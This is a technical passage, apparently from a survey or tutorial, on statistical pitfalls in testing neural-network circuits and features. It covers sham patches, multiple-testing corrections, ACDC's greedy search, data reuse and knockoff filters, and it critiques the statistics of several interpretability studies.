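In a sham patch, the tester runs the full procedure with a donor that should make no difference. Using the original prompt as its own donor should leave the output unchanged, so any effect indicates a programming error. The tester can then use a nearly identical donor, such as the IOI sentence with "store" changed to "school" but the same names in the same positions. If the head under test carries only information about names, this patch should have little effect. A large effect suggests that the head also carries other information or that mixing activations from two runs is itself changing the output.

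A small effect is less informative, because a donor nearly identical to the original may cause no damage even if the real donor causes a lot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the possible interaction shrinks as the original and donor activations become more similar. The tester should also look for donors that move the activation as far as the real ones do without changing the relevant feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

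Sham patches also miss dormant pathways that respond only to the feature being tested. In the copying network, a sham donor has the same x as the original, so patching H1 + H2 changes nothing and the misleading direction passes the sham check.

### A sweep of intervention strength

The tester can also replace the activation gradually, using

(1 − s) × original activation + s × donor activation

and raising s from 0 to 1. A sudden jump in the output may mean that a new pathway has become active. Going beyond s = 1 is risky, because the activation may then be more extreme than either natural value. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Liu and Chen found that directions learned on an unmodified model could also trigger planted pathways when the patches were larger than normal.

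A smooth curve doesn't rule out a problem. In the copying network, the output under the misleading patch is 1 + 4s, which is a straight line. For six IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change. A jump can be a normal part of the computation, since many units respond only above a threshold, so the tester would need to check whether natural inputs produce the same jump.

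### Agreement across ablation types

If a component matters under mean, resample and optimal ablation, its effect is less likely to come from one unfortunate choice of replacement. If resample ablation damages performance much more than optimal ablation does, most of the effect measured by resampling isn't due to lost information. The tester should choose the set of ablations in advance and report all the results, because choosing the most favourable one afterwards would bias the test. The Tracr example shows that when the methods disagree, the tester should first check whether they remove the same information.

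Agreement between methods can still be misleading if they all create the same kind of unusual state. In the copying network, fixing H1 + H2 at any constant makes the output independent of x. Zero, mean and optimal ablation therefore all suggest that the direction is essential, and resample ablation makes the output follow the donor. Patching all of H1 and H2 shows that the direction is not essential, because the output stays at 1. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP layer had a much smaller effect than patching the direction, which raised the same doubt. This comparison can also lead a tester to reject a genuine direction if the component carries another signal with the opposite effect, so a tester who finds a discrepancy should patch the remaining parts of the component separately.

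## Correcting for many tests and for choosing the circuit on the same data

A tester who patches each part of a component separately is running several tests, and searching for a circuit involves far more. The graph of GPT-2 small that Conmy and colleagues searched has 32,923 edges. If a tester checked each edge at the 5% level and none of them mattered, about 1,646 would look significant, which is more than the 1,041 edges in their version of the hand-built IOI circuit. Neuroscientists have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), 80 biological neurons give 6,320 possible directed connections, so independent tests at the 5% level would produce about 316 false ones if none of the connections were real.

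### Two error rates and three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false rejection across all the tests. For ten independent tests of useless edges at the 5% level, it is about 40%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported, where a report with no findings counts as zero. Controlling the FDR is less strict, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer it for exploratory work.

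Suppose a tester has m p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, and wants an error rate of at most α. There are three common procedures:

- **Bonferroni** rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. This controls the family-wise error rate.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg (BH)** finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iα/m, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. This controls the FDR if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.
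- **Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY)** works like BH but divides each cut-off by c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This controls the FDR under any dependence.

Take ten edges and α = 0.05. The table shows the six smallest p-values, and the other four are all 0.20 or more.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | BH cut-off | BY cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
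| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

Without a correction, the tester would report six edges. Bonferroni leaves two, BH five and BY one. BH includes the fourth edge, which misses its own cut-off, because the fifth edge meets its cut-off. BY is stricter than Bonferroni here even though it controls a weaker error rate. It is more lenient than Bonferroni only when the number of findings exceeds c(m), which is 2.9 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,923 tests.

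A researcher who claims that every edge in a circuit belongs there needs to control the family-wise error rate, while one who is collecting candidate edges for further study can accept a known share of false positives.

A correction can also make a test easier for a circuit to pass. A circuit passes the minimality test of Shi and colleagues if the test finds no spare edges. The Bonferroni correction makes the test less likely to find one, which helps large circuits most. The p-value cut-off for calling an edge spare is 0.005 in a circuit of 10 edges but 0.00005 in a circuit of 1,000.

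### The cost of small p-values

A rank-based p-value from B random draws can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 1,000 edges, Bonferroni at 5% requires p-values of 0.00005 or less, so

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/1,000, which gives B ≥ 19,999.

That is about 20 million draws for the 1,000 edges. Testing all 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small would take 658,459 draws per edge, or nearly 22 billion in total. If each draw means running the network again on 50 prompts, that is more than a trillion runs. Burns and colleagues considered even thousands of draws per feature intractable when a large generative model has to produce each replacement.

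BH needs fewer draws if many edges matter. If 50 of the 1,000 edges are more extreme than all of their draws, their shared p-value must be at most 50 × 0.05/1,000, or 0.0025, so 399 draws per edge are enough. BY would need 2,994 draws per edge.

The tester can avoid the limit by choosing a null hypothesis for which the distribution of the statistic is known. For example, the null hypothesis could be that removing an edge changes the logit difference by more than 0.1 on at most half of all prompts. If the change exceeds 0.1 on all of 15 randomly drawn prompts, the p-value is at most 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003. This test takes 15 ablated runs instead of 19,999, and the tester has to state how large an effect must be to count.

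Comparing an edge with the 90th percentile of useless edges also takes little compute, since an edge that beats all of 100 useless ones gets a p-value of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. But a tenth of useless edges really do rank above that percentile, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them.

The tester can also save runs by testing groups of edges first. Suppose the tester divides 1,000 edges into 20 groups of 50, ablates each group as a whole, and tests it at the 0.0025 level, which takes 399 draws per group. If two groups pass, the tester examines only their 100 edges, at the full Bonferroni level of 0.00005. The total is about 2 million draws instead of 20 million, and the family-wise error rate for single edges is still at most 5%. Group tests can miss edges with opposite effects, which can cancel when ablated together, but they can also reveal edges that substitute for each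 other, which tests of single edges would miss.

An e-value, an alternative to a p-value, is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and at most a 0.005% chance of reaching 20,000, which is the threshold the Bonferroni correction requires for 1,000 edges. To build an e-value for the half-of-all-prompts hypothesis, the tester starts at 1 and, for each prompt, multiplies by 1.5 if the change exceeds 0.1 and by 0.5 otherwise. If the change exceeds 0.1 on each of the first 25 prompts, the e-value reaches 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000.

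The p-value needed only 15 successes, so the e-value is less powerful here. But the average of several e-values is still an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so a tester can combine results from several sets of donors this way. Averaging p-values does not generally give a valid p-value. A version of BH for e-values also controls the FDR under any dependence without the factor c(m). With e-values, the tester can also look at the evidence after every prompt, which ordinary p-values do not allow.

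The riskiest shortcut is to fit a curve to a modest number of draws and read very small p-values from its tail. Suppose the observed statistic is 5 standard deviations above the average of 999 draws. Under a normal curve, the p-value is 0.0000003. Under a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation, it is 0.0007, over 2,000 times larger. With 1,000 edges, only the first p-value passes a Bonferroni correction. It is hard to tell from the draws which curve is right, because even under the t distribution we would expect fewer than one of the 999 to fall that far out. Faithfulness scores on individual IOI prompts include extreme outliers, so circuit data could plausibly have heavy tails.

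### Edges are not independent tests

Testers usually run every ablation on the same prompts, so a few unusual prompts can raise the measured effects of hundreds of edges at once. An unusual set of donors can do the same. The effects of edges on the same path would be dependent even with unlimited data. If component A affects the output only through component B, and B carries nothing else, cutting the edge from A to B has the same effect as cutting the edge from B to the output, so significant results for both edges would be only one piece of evidence.

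Bonferroni and BY remain valid under all these kinds of dependence, but BH may not. Shared prompts often make p-values rise and fall together, and BH remains valid under that kind of dependence. However, some IOI heads raise the logit difference while others lower it. If both kinds are more active on the same prompts, the measured effects of their edges move in opposite directions, and BH's guarantee may not apply.

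When tests are dependent, controlling the FDR does not guarantee that most edges in a reported circuit are real. In an extreme case, 1,000 useless edges always have identical p-values. At a 5% level, BH then reports no edges 95% of the time and all 1,000 the other 5%. The FDR is exactly 5%, but any circuit a tester gets consists entirely of false edges.

Long paths can also make the share of false findings look small. If a report lists 95 edges from one real path and five false edges, only 5% of its findings are false when the tester counts edges, but five of six are false when the tester counts the path as one finding. The tester should therefore decide before testing whether to count edges or paths.

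BY controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests, but for 32,923 edges it amounts to running BH at 0.46% instead of 5%. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests for groups of linked elements in neural representations, found that Bonferroni, BH and BY selected almost the same groups. The p-values of the accepted and rejected groups were several orders of magnitude apart, so every cut-off fell in the gap. Rank-based p-values from a few hundred draws can't produce such a gap, so the choice of correction matters more for them.

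### A greedy search tests a moving hypothesis

Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), makes one decision about every edge. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge that enters a component, ablate it together with all the edges removed so far. Measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced graph, which is zero when they are identical.
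3. If ablating the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

Conmy and colleagues describe each removal as a simple causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which an edge either matters or doesn't. Each hypothesis is conditional on the edges already removed. Suppose a component is active if it receives a signal from A or B, and both are sending one. If ACDC ablates the edge from A first, B keeps the component active, so ACDC removes that edge. Ablating the edge from B then switches the component off, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep the edge from A and remove the edge from B. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer of this kind, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. The order also mattered in a trained network, where they got better results on the induction task by visiting heads in increasing index order.

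A p-value for "A is useless while B is intact" therefore gives no error rate for "A is useless once B is gone". What would count as a false discovery in this example is also unclear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Repeating the search with new prompts of the same kind gave different edges, but the resulting circuits worked interchangeably. The paper suggests that small differences between inputs tip greedy pruning towards one edge or another. An edge that appears in only one of these circuits may be a legitimate alternative rather than an error.

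The threshold τ isn't an error rate either. Suppose τ = 0.01, and the measured effect of a useless edge has a standard error of 0.0061 because of chance variation between prompts. ACDC then keeps a useless edge about 5% of the time. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and ACDC then keeps a useless edge about 0.05% of the time. If all 32,923 edges were useless, the expected number kept would fall from about 1,650 to about 17 with no change in τ. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for IOI.

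The threshold τ also does not limit the total increase in divergence. In one run with τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and removed 32,480. If each removal had raised the divergence by just under τ, the total increase would have been about 129. Actual increases are mostly far smaller, and some removals lower the divergence, but we can only tell whether the total is acceptable by measuring the final circuit.

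*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that common algorithms for inferring causal graphs from data run hundreds or thousands of tests in one search, usually without correction, because their users treat the significance level as a tuning parameter. The survey warns that a 5% error rate for each test does not control the error rate of the whole graph. Conmy and colleagues similarly treat τ as a tuning parameter and try many values.

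A tester can repeat the whole search on a network that should contain no circuit for the task, instead of correcting for each step. Conmy and colleagues shuffled some of the weights within each layer of their trained networks, then searched for circuits that reproduced the original networks' outputs. All three of their search methods did much better on the trained networks. But the two methods other than ACDC also made some progress on the shuffled networks, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

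### Reusing the discovery prompts

Testing a finished circuit on the same prompts used to select it can give a badly wrong result. This can happen even if the tester runs a single test on the whole circuit instead of testing each edge, so that there is only one p-value and apparently nothing to correct.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 independent edges have no average effect on the logit difference, and their effects add up. Each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.01. A tester who keeps every edge with a measured effect above 0.02 will keep about 23 edges by chance.

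| | Same 100 prompts | 100 fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a selected edge | 0.024 | 0 |
| Combined effect of the 23 edges | 0.54 | 0 |
| Standard error of the combined effect | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Chance that a one-sided 5% test finds an effect | Almost 100% | 5% |

On the discovery prompts, the circuit's estimated effect is 11 standard errors above zero, even though none of its edges has any real effect. The selection step kept the edges whose random errors were large and positive, and the final test summed those errors.

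Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured it in simulations by picking the largest of many estimates and computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when there was no real signal, 78% of the time with a medium signal, and 89% with a strong one. Reusing data is therefore most misleading when the evidence is weak. In the example with 1,000 edges, 10,000 discovery prompts would reduce each standard error to 0.001, and almost no useless edge would exceed the threshold of 0.02.

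Bonferroni helps with the winner's curse but can fail when chance puts a wrong candidate first. In another simulation, one candidate had a real effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the selected candidate contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a wrong candidate came first. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue that an interval should be reliable for whichever candidate is selected, though they acknowledge that this stricter standard sometimes leaves almost no power.

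### Fresh prompts, and the alternatives

The simplest remedy is to test the circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. A program generates the IOI prompts, so new ones are easy to produce. If the number of prompts is fixed, the tester can split them into two sets. Many circuit researchers already use separate prompts for discovery and evaluation. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses 500 examples for each, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses 256 for each by default.

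Splitting a small dataset leaves little data for either the search or the test. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, so an even split leaves 20 for each, and the test's standard error is 41% larger than it would be with all 40.

A tester can rely on a second set of prompts only for the first decision made with it. If the tester runs ACDC at 20 thresholds and picks the circuit that scores best on the second set, that set has become part of the search, and the final test needs a third. Bootstrapping, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the same data, doesn't replace fresh prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use it to select edges with consistent scores. This removes some unstable edges, but every resample comes from the original prompts and shares their peculiarities.

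The fresh prompts also have to cover the kinds of prompt the claim is about. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Testing a circuit on new prompts from the templates used to find it would not reveal this. For a claim about the task in general, the tester should set aside whole templates for the test.

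Testing a circuit on fresh data doesn't correct a flawed score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* keeps its discovery prompts separate from its test data, but in one set of circuits found by the same method, ranking pairs by faithfulness gave the wrong order in 24.4% of comparisons under resample ablation and 46.2% under mean ablation.

Besides data splitting, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes two remedies for a tester who has to reuse the data. One is simultaneous inference, which makes the result valid for every candidate the search could have selected. In GPT-2 small, there are 2³²⁹²³ possible sets of edges. Suppose a circuit's score is the share of prompts on which it prefers the same name as the full model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1.14 million prompts are enough to be 95% confident that no circuit's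 measured share exceeds its true share by more than ten percentage points. For one circuit chosen in advance, or tested on fresh prompts, 150 are enough.

The other is selective inference, which computes the p-value from only those datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose the best of several independent candidates scores 3.0 standard errors above zero. An ordinary one-sided p-value would be 0.0013. But this candidate could have won only by beating the runner-up, so the calculation divides by the probability of exceeding the runner-up's score:

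p = P(Z > winner's score) / P(Z > runner-up's score)

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the runner-up scored 1.0, p is 0.0085. If it scored 2.8, p is 0.53, and the evidence has disappeared. Neufeld and colleagues explain that in such close contests the confidence intervals can become extremely wide.

Selective inference also requires an exact description of every dataset that would have led to the same choice. Until recently, statisticians mostly had to derive this description by hand for each algorithm. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) automates this derivation for a broad class of algorithms, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the approach to clusters found in a neural network's internal representations. ACDC would be much harder to handle, because one search in GPT-2 small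 involves 32,923 decisions that depend on one another. The prompts are also discrete text, whereas many of these methods assume normally distributed data. When prompts can be generated, selective inference seems to offer little advantage over testing the circuit on a fresh sample.

Using fresh prompts also greatly reduces the number of draws needed to test individual edges. On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges. The tester can fix this circuit and then, on new prompts, test the effect of removing each edge while the other 67 stay in place. The Bonferroni correction then covers 68 tests instead of 32,923, so a rank-based test needs 1,359 draws per edge instead of 658,459. The null hypotheses no longer change during the procedure, because every edge is tested within the same fixed circuit. These tests can't recover an edge that the search wrongly discarded, such as the second of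 two interchangeable inputs.

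## Knockoffs: selecting components with a bounded share of false findings

The knockoff method does not use p-values, so it avoids the many draws per component that rank-based tests need. The tester makes one synthetic copy of each component's activation, fits a single model to the originals and copies together, and selects the components that clearly outperform their copies. The average share of false findings (the FDR) stays at or below a chosen level q, regardless of how the components depend on one another.

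Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for linear regression. Candès and colleagues extended them to any relationship between the variables and the outcome, calling the extension model-X knockoffs. Like the conditional randomization test, which they also proposed, model-X knockoffs require the tester to know the distribution of the variables. The conditional randomization test can find more real effects, but it needs more model fits as the number of variables grows, whereas knockoffs need only one.

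### The swap property

Suppose a tester records p activations, X₁ to Xₚ, on many prompts, together with an outcome Y. An activation is null if Y is independent of it given all the other activations. The tester generates the knockoffs, X̃₁ to X̃ₚ, without looking at Y. They must also have the swap property: exchanging any set of activations with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With three activations, for example, swapping the second and third requires that

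(X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃).

Shuffling each activation among the prompts does not achieve this. Let A and B again be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and let the outcome equal A, so that B is null. A shuffled copy of B is no longer correlated with A, so B would always score higher than the copy. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) point out in *Deep Knockoffs* that shuffling whole prompts fails for the same reason, even though it keeps the copies of A and B together. The copy of B has to be as closely related to the real A as B is.

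For normally distributed activations with covariance matrix Σ, there is an exact construction. Each knockoff has the same covariance as its original with every other variable, and its covariance with the original itself is lower by an amount sⱼ. The tester draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean X − XΣ⁻¹D and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the sⱼ. Larger values of sⱼ make the knockoffs less like the originals and so give the test more power, but they can't exceed what Σ allows. For A and B, the largest equal values are 0.2, and the formula gives

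Ã = (18B − A)/19 + noise

B̃ = (18A − B)/19 + the same noise,

where the noise has a variance of about 0.19. B̃ then has a correlation of 0.9 with A, just as B does, and 0.8 with B.

For other distributions, the tester can in principle build the knockoffs one at a time, drawing each from the conditional distribution of its original given all the other activations and the knockoffs already made. Candès and colleagues prove that this method always works but acknowledge that it may be very complicated in practice.

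### Why the sign of W is a coin flip

The tester next gives every original and every knockoff an importance score and computes

Wⱼ = score of Xⱼ − score of X̃ⱼ.

If the score is the absolute correlation with the outcome, A scores 1 and its knockoff 0.8, so W is about 0.2 for A. B and its knockoff both score about 0.9, so W for B is close to zero and only chance determines its sign. Researchers usually use richer scores, such as the size of a coefficient in a penalised regression or a variable's importance in a random forest. Any score is allowed if the procedure treats originals and knockoffs alike, so that swapping two columns of data only swaps their scores.

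Swapping B and B̃ therefore turns W into −W. Because B is null and the tester made B̃ without using the outcome, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the whole dataset, including the outcome, so W and −W have the same distribution. The argument applies to any set of null activations at once, so given the sizes of all the W values, the signs of the null ones are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. For an activation that matters, W tends to be positive.

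A correlation score is computed from one activation at a time, but a model fitted to all of them can also find activations that matter only in combination. In an example from Candès and colleagues, two independent binary variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two variables together determine the outcome, although neither is related to it alone. Both are therefore non-null, and a score from a model that can represent the combination can detect them.

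### The knockoff+ threshold

Because null values are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, the number of large negative values shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are false. The knockoff+ filter uses the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of W values at or below −t) / (number of W values at or above t) ≤ q

and selects every activation with W at or above t. Take ten values: 5.1, 4.2, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, −1.9, 1.5, −1.0 and 0.4. With q = 0.2, the filter tries their absolute values as thresholds, starting with the smallest:

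| Threshold t | At or below −t | At or above t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The filter stops at 2.2 and selects the first six activations.

The added 1 matters here, as it does in a permutation p-value. Without it, the estimate at t = 1.5 would be 1/7, or 0.14, and the filter would select a seventh activation. Candès and colleagues show that the looser filter without the 1 controls only a modified rate, in which the number of false findings is divided by the number of selections plus 1/q.

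The added 1 also sets a minimum size for any selection. At q = 0.1, the estimate can't fall to 0.1 unless at least ten values lie above the threshold, even if none lies below −t. The filter therefore selects either nothing or at least ten activations, and in the earlier example with ten values it selects nothing. At q = 0.05, the minimum is 20.

This limit matters for small circuits. In *In-Context Fixation*, four attention heads accounted for most of the effect, but the filter can't return four heads unless q is at least 0.25. It can return 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, at q = 0.1, but only if no more than one head has a W at or below −t. Testing each head separately with a Bonferroni correction has no minimum list size, so it suits a small circuit better.

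### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders have many more candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the 32,768 features of an autoencoder trained on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The outcome came from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that people labelled positive or negative.

Enkhbayar ran the model on 4,096 of these sentences, kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and made Gaussian knockoffs of them. A penalised logistic regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 columns, and W was the absolute value of a feature's coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the filter selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise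 or spurious correlations.

The 75% figure doesn't follow even if the knockoffs are perfect. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is small or because similar features carry the same information. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. At least half of all null features should be in the second group, so at most about 360 of the 512 features are null and roughly 150 or more are informative. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W as a sign that features are misleading, but a null feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one of the same size.

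The guarantee limits the average share of false features to 10% over many repetitions of the study. The share in any one list can be higher, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false, although the paper suggests otherwise.

Two other figures in the paper are weak support. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, which Enkhbayar calls a signal-to-noise ratio, but the filter selects features for their high W. Even if W were pure normal noise, the average of the top quarter would be twice the average absolute value of the rest. The regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but these were the sentences used to fit it. An unpenalised linear fit with 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right, though the penalty lowers this figure. One passage attributes the 77.4% to the 129 selected features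 alone, which would make it more impressive. Either way, the regression would have to be tested on new sentences to show how much of its accuracy comes from overfitting.

The use of Gaussian knockoffs is a more serious problem, because autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. If a feature equals 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, a normal copy with the same mean and variance is negative 41% of the time and practically never exactly zero. The construction matches means and covariances but misses other kinds of dependence, such as two features being active on exactly the same sentences. A null feature can then score higher than its knockoff because the knockoff is a worse substitute for the features that matter. The paper describes its guarantee as free of normality assumptions, but its abstract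 correctly makes the guarantee conditional on a Gaussian approximation to the features' distribution.

Filtering by activity ignores the labels, so it does not bias the selection, but it changes the hypothesis being tested. The filter keeps 512 features, 1.6% of the autoencoder's total, and the study tests whether each one adds information about the labels beyond the other 511. A selected feature may be informative only because it correlates with one that the filter removed. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may also miss rare but important features.

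The choice of outcome limits the conclusion most. The label records a person's judgement of the sentence, and the analysis does not use Pythia's own output, so a feature can be selected even if nothing later in the network uses it. Such a result may reveal little about the network. In the probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes could decode sentiment from BERT with random weights about as well as from the trained model. Enkhbayar's study is reasonable evidence that sentiment can be decoded from some of these features, with an uncertain error rate, but not that Pythia uses them. Enkhbayar notes that association with the task need not imply causal importance.

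### NeuCEPT and the choice of outcome

Others had used knockoffs in interpretability before Enkhbayar, who presents the study as the first to do so. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) used them to select neurons, with the network's own output as the outcome. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) used them to select the human-understandable concepts that matter for an image classification.

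NeuCEPT runs the network on images of a chosen class, such as "goldfish", and records the activations of the neurons in one layer and the output for that class. The knockoff filter then selects the neurons that carry information about the output. The method repeats this for other layers, then groups the images by the activations of the selected neurons to check whether the network reaches the same answer in different ways.

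Vu and colleagues express the error rate as precision, which is one minus the FDR. They used precision levels of 0.9 to 0.98 for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a larger network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, they used 0.4 to 0.8, which allows 20% to 60% of the selected neurons to be false findings on average.

One test of NeuCEPT used a network with a known training history. LeNet first learned to recognise the ten digits and was then retrained to report only whether a digit is odd or even. A second network learned only the odd-or-even task. If the first network still distinguishes the digits internally, its selected neurons should sort the images by digit better than those of the second network. The neurons selected by NeuCEPT consistently showed this difference, while those selected by the four attribution methods used for comparison did not show it at every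 layer.

Vu and colleagues also added noise to a layer while protecting the neurons that each method ranked highest. In most experiments, accuracy stayed higher when they protected NeuCEPT's choices. This is evidence that the network uses these neurons, but it comes from the ablation, not the knockoffs. Neither check measures the FDR, because nobody knows which neurons are null.

Using the network's output as the outcome creates another difficulty, because the activations in a layer of a network like LeNet completely determine the output. A neuron is then null only if the output does not depend on it for these images or if the other neurons already determine its value. As Burns and colleagues observed about input features, conditional independence almost never holds for a neural network. If almost every neuron in a layer is non-null, a list of neurons chosen at random would also have an FDR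 close to zero, so the guarantee provides little information about the selected neurons.

Using a human label as the outcome avoids this problem, because the activations do not fully determine a person's judgement, but the test is then less directly about the network's behaviour. The tester could instead keep the network's output as the outcome and record only some of the components, so that the recorded activations do not fully determine the output. A component may then be selected because it is correlated with an unrecorded component that affects the output.

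### Selecting inputs and deleting weights

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses a filter to select input variables, although its title might suggest a method for finding circuits. The researchers train a network on all the inputs and their knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. An input scores highly if its weights stay nonzero under a large penalty. Because training is partly random, they repeat it and, in most versions of the method, keep the inputs selected in at least half the runs.

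Simplification is a separate step that deletes the weights that vanish under the smallest penalties, up to a share chosen in advance, such as 30% or 50%. The FDR guarantee does not cover these deletions, so it doesn't establish whether the remaining weights form a circuit.

Liao and colleagues tested knockoff selection on simulated data. With 100 normally distributed inputs, 33 of them relevant, one version selected 79% of the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. With inputs from a skewed gamma distribution, some versions had a false discovery rate as high as 0.3 at a target of 0.1. They attribute this to knockoffs that match only the means and covariances of the inputs. Enkhbayar made knockoffs the same way for features that are probably far more skewed.

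Liao and colleagues selected seven of the 30 measurements in a breast cancer dataset at q = 0.01 and predicted the diagnosis with 98.25% accuracy, but that accuracy doesn't show whether any of the seven is a false finding. The knockoff+ filter could not have selected any measurements, because at q = 0.01 it needs at least 100 selections. They used the version without the 1 that knockoff+ adds to its estimate of the number of false selections. Under the modified guarantee for that version, a filter that always selected seven variables could include about one false selection on average, an FDR of 15% instead of 1%.

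### How wrong the knockoffs can be

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculate how much the FDR can rise when the tester has only an estimate of the activations' distribution. For activation j, let P be its true probability density given the other activations, and Q the density that the tester assumed. The error measure is

KLⱼ = sum over prompts of log [ P(x) Q(x̃) / (Q(x) P(x̃)) ],

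where x is the real value on a prompt and x̃ is the knockoff's value. It measures how easily someone who knew the true distribution could tell the original from the knockoff, and it is zero if Q = P. For knockoff+, and for any ε of zero or more,

FDR ≤ q × e^ε + probability that KLⱼ exceeds ε for at least one null activation.

An FDR target of 10% becomes a bound of 11% if every KLⱼ is at most 0.1, and 27% if every KLⱼ is at most 1. When the knockoffs are poor for only some activations, false findings among the well-modelled activations still make up at most q × e^ε of the selection on average.

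Errors in the assumed distribution add up over prompts. Suppose the log ratio for a single prompt never exceeds δ. With 4,096 prompts and 512 activations, as in the autoencoder study, a formula from Barber and colleagues limits every KLⱼ to about 0.32 when δ is 0.001, which gives an FDR of at most 14%. When δ is 0.01, the limit is about 3.4 and the bound on the FDR exceeds 100%. The bound is therefore useful only if the assumed distribution is accurate to about a tenth of a percent.

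The bound gives no protection for Gaussian knockoffs of sparse features. It requires the true and assumed distributions to allow the same values, but a sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs, and a normal distribution gives that value a probability of zero.

Barber and colleagues also prove that some selection procedures exceed the target by nearly this much, so no other bound could be much tighter in general. But those procedures exploit the flaws in the knockoffs. A score designed to predict the outcome uses only part of the data and may not be sensitive to the flaws, so the actual FDR is often much lower. *Deep Knockoffs* likewise reports that the normal approximation often works well in practice, although the approximation can't guarantee control of the FDR.

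A tester can reduce the error by recording more activations without outcomes. For normally distributed activations in which each depends directly on only a few others, Barber and colleagues show that it is enough if the sample used to estimate the distribution is much larger than

n × k × (log p)²,

where n is the number of prompts in the test and k is the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix. With 4,096 prompts and 512 activations, this is about 160,000 even when k = 1, its lowest possible value. Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 sentences used in the test. A researcher who can run the network on unlabelled text could easily collect far more.

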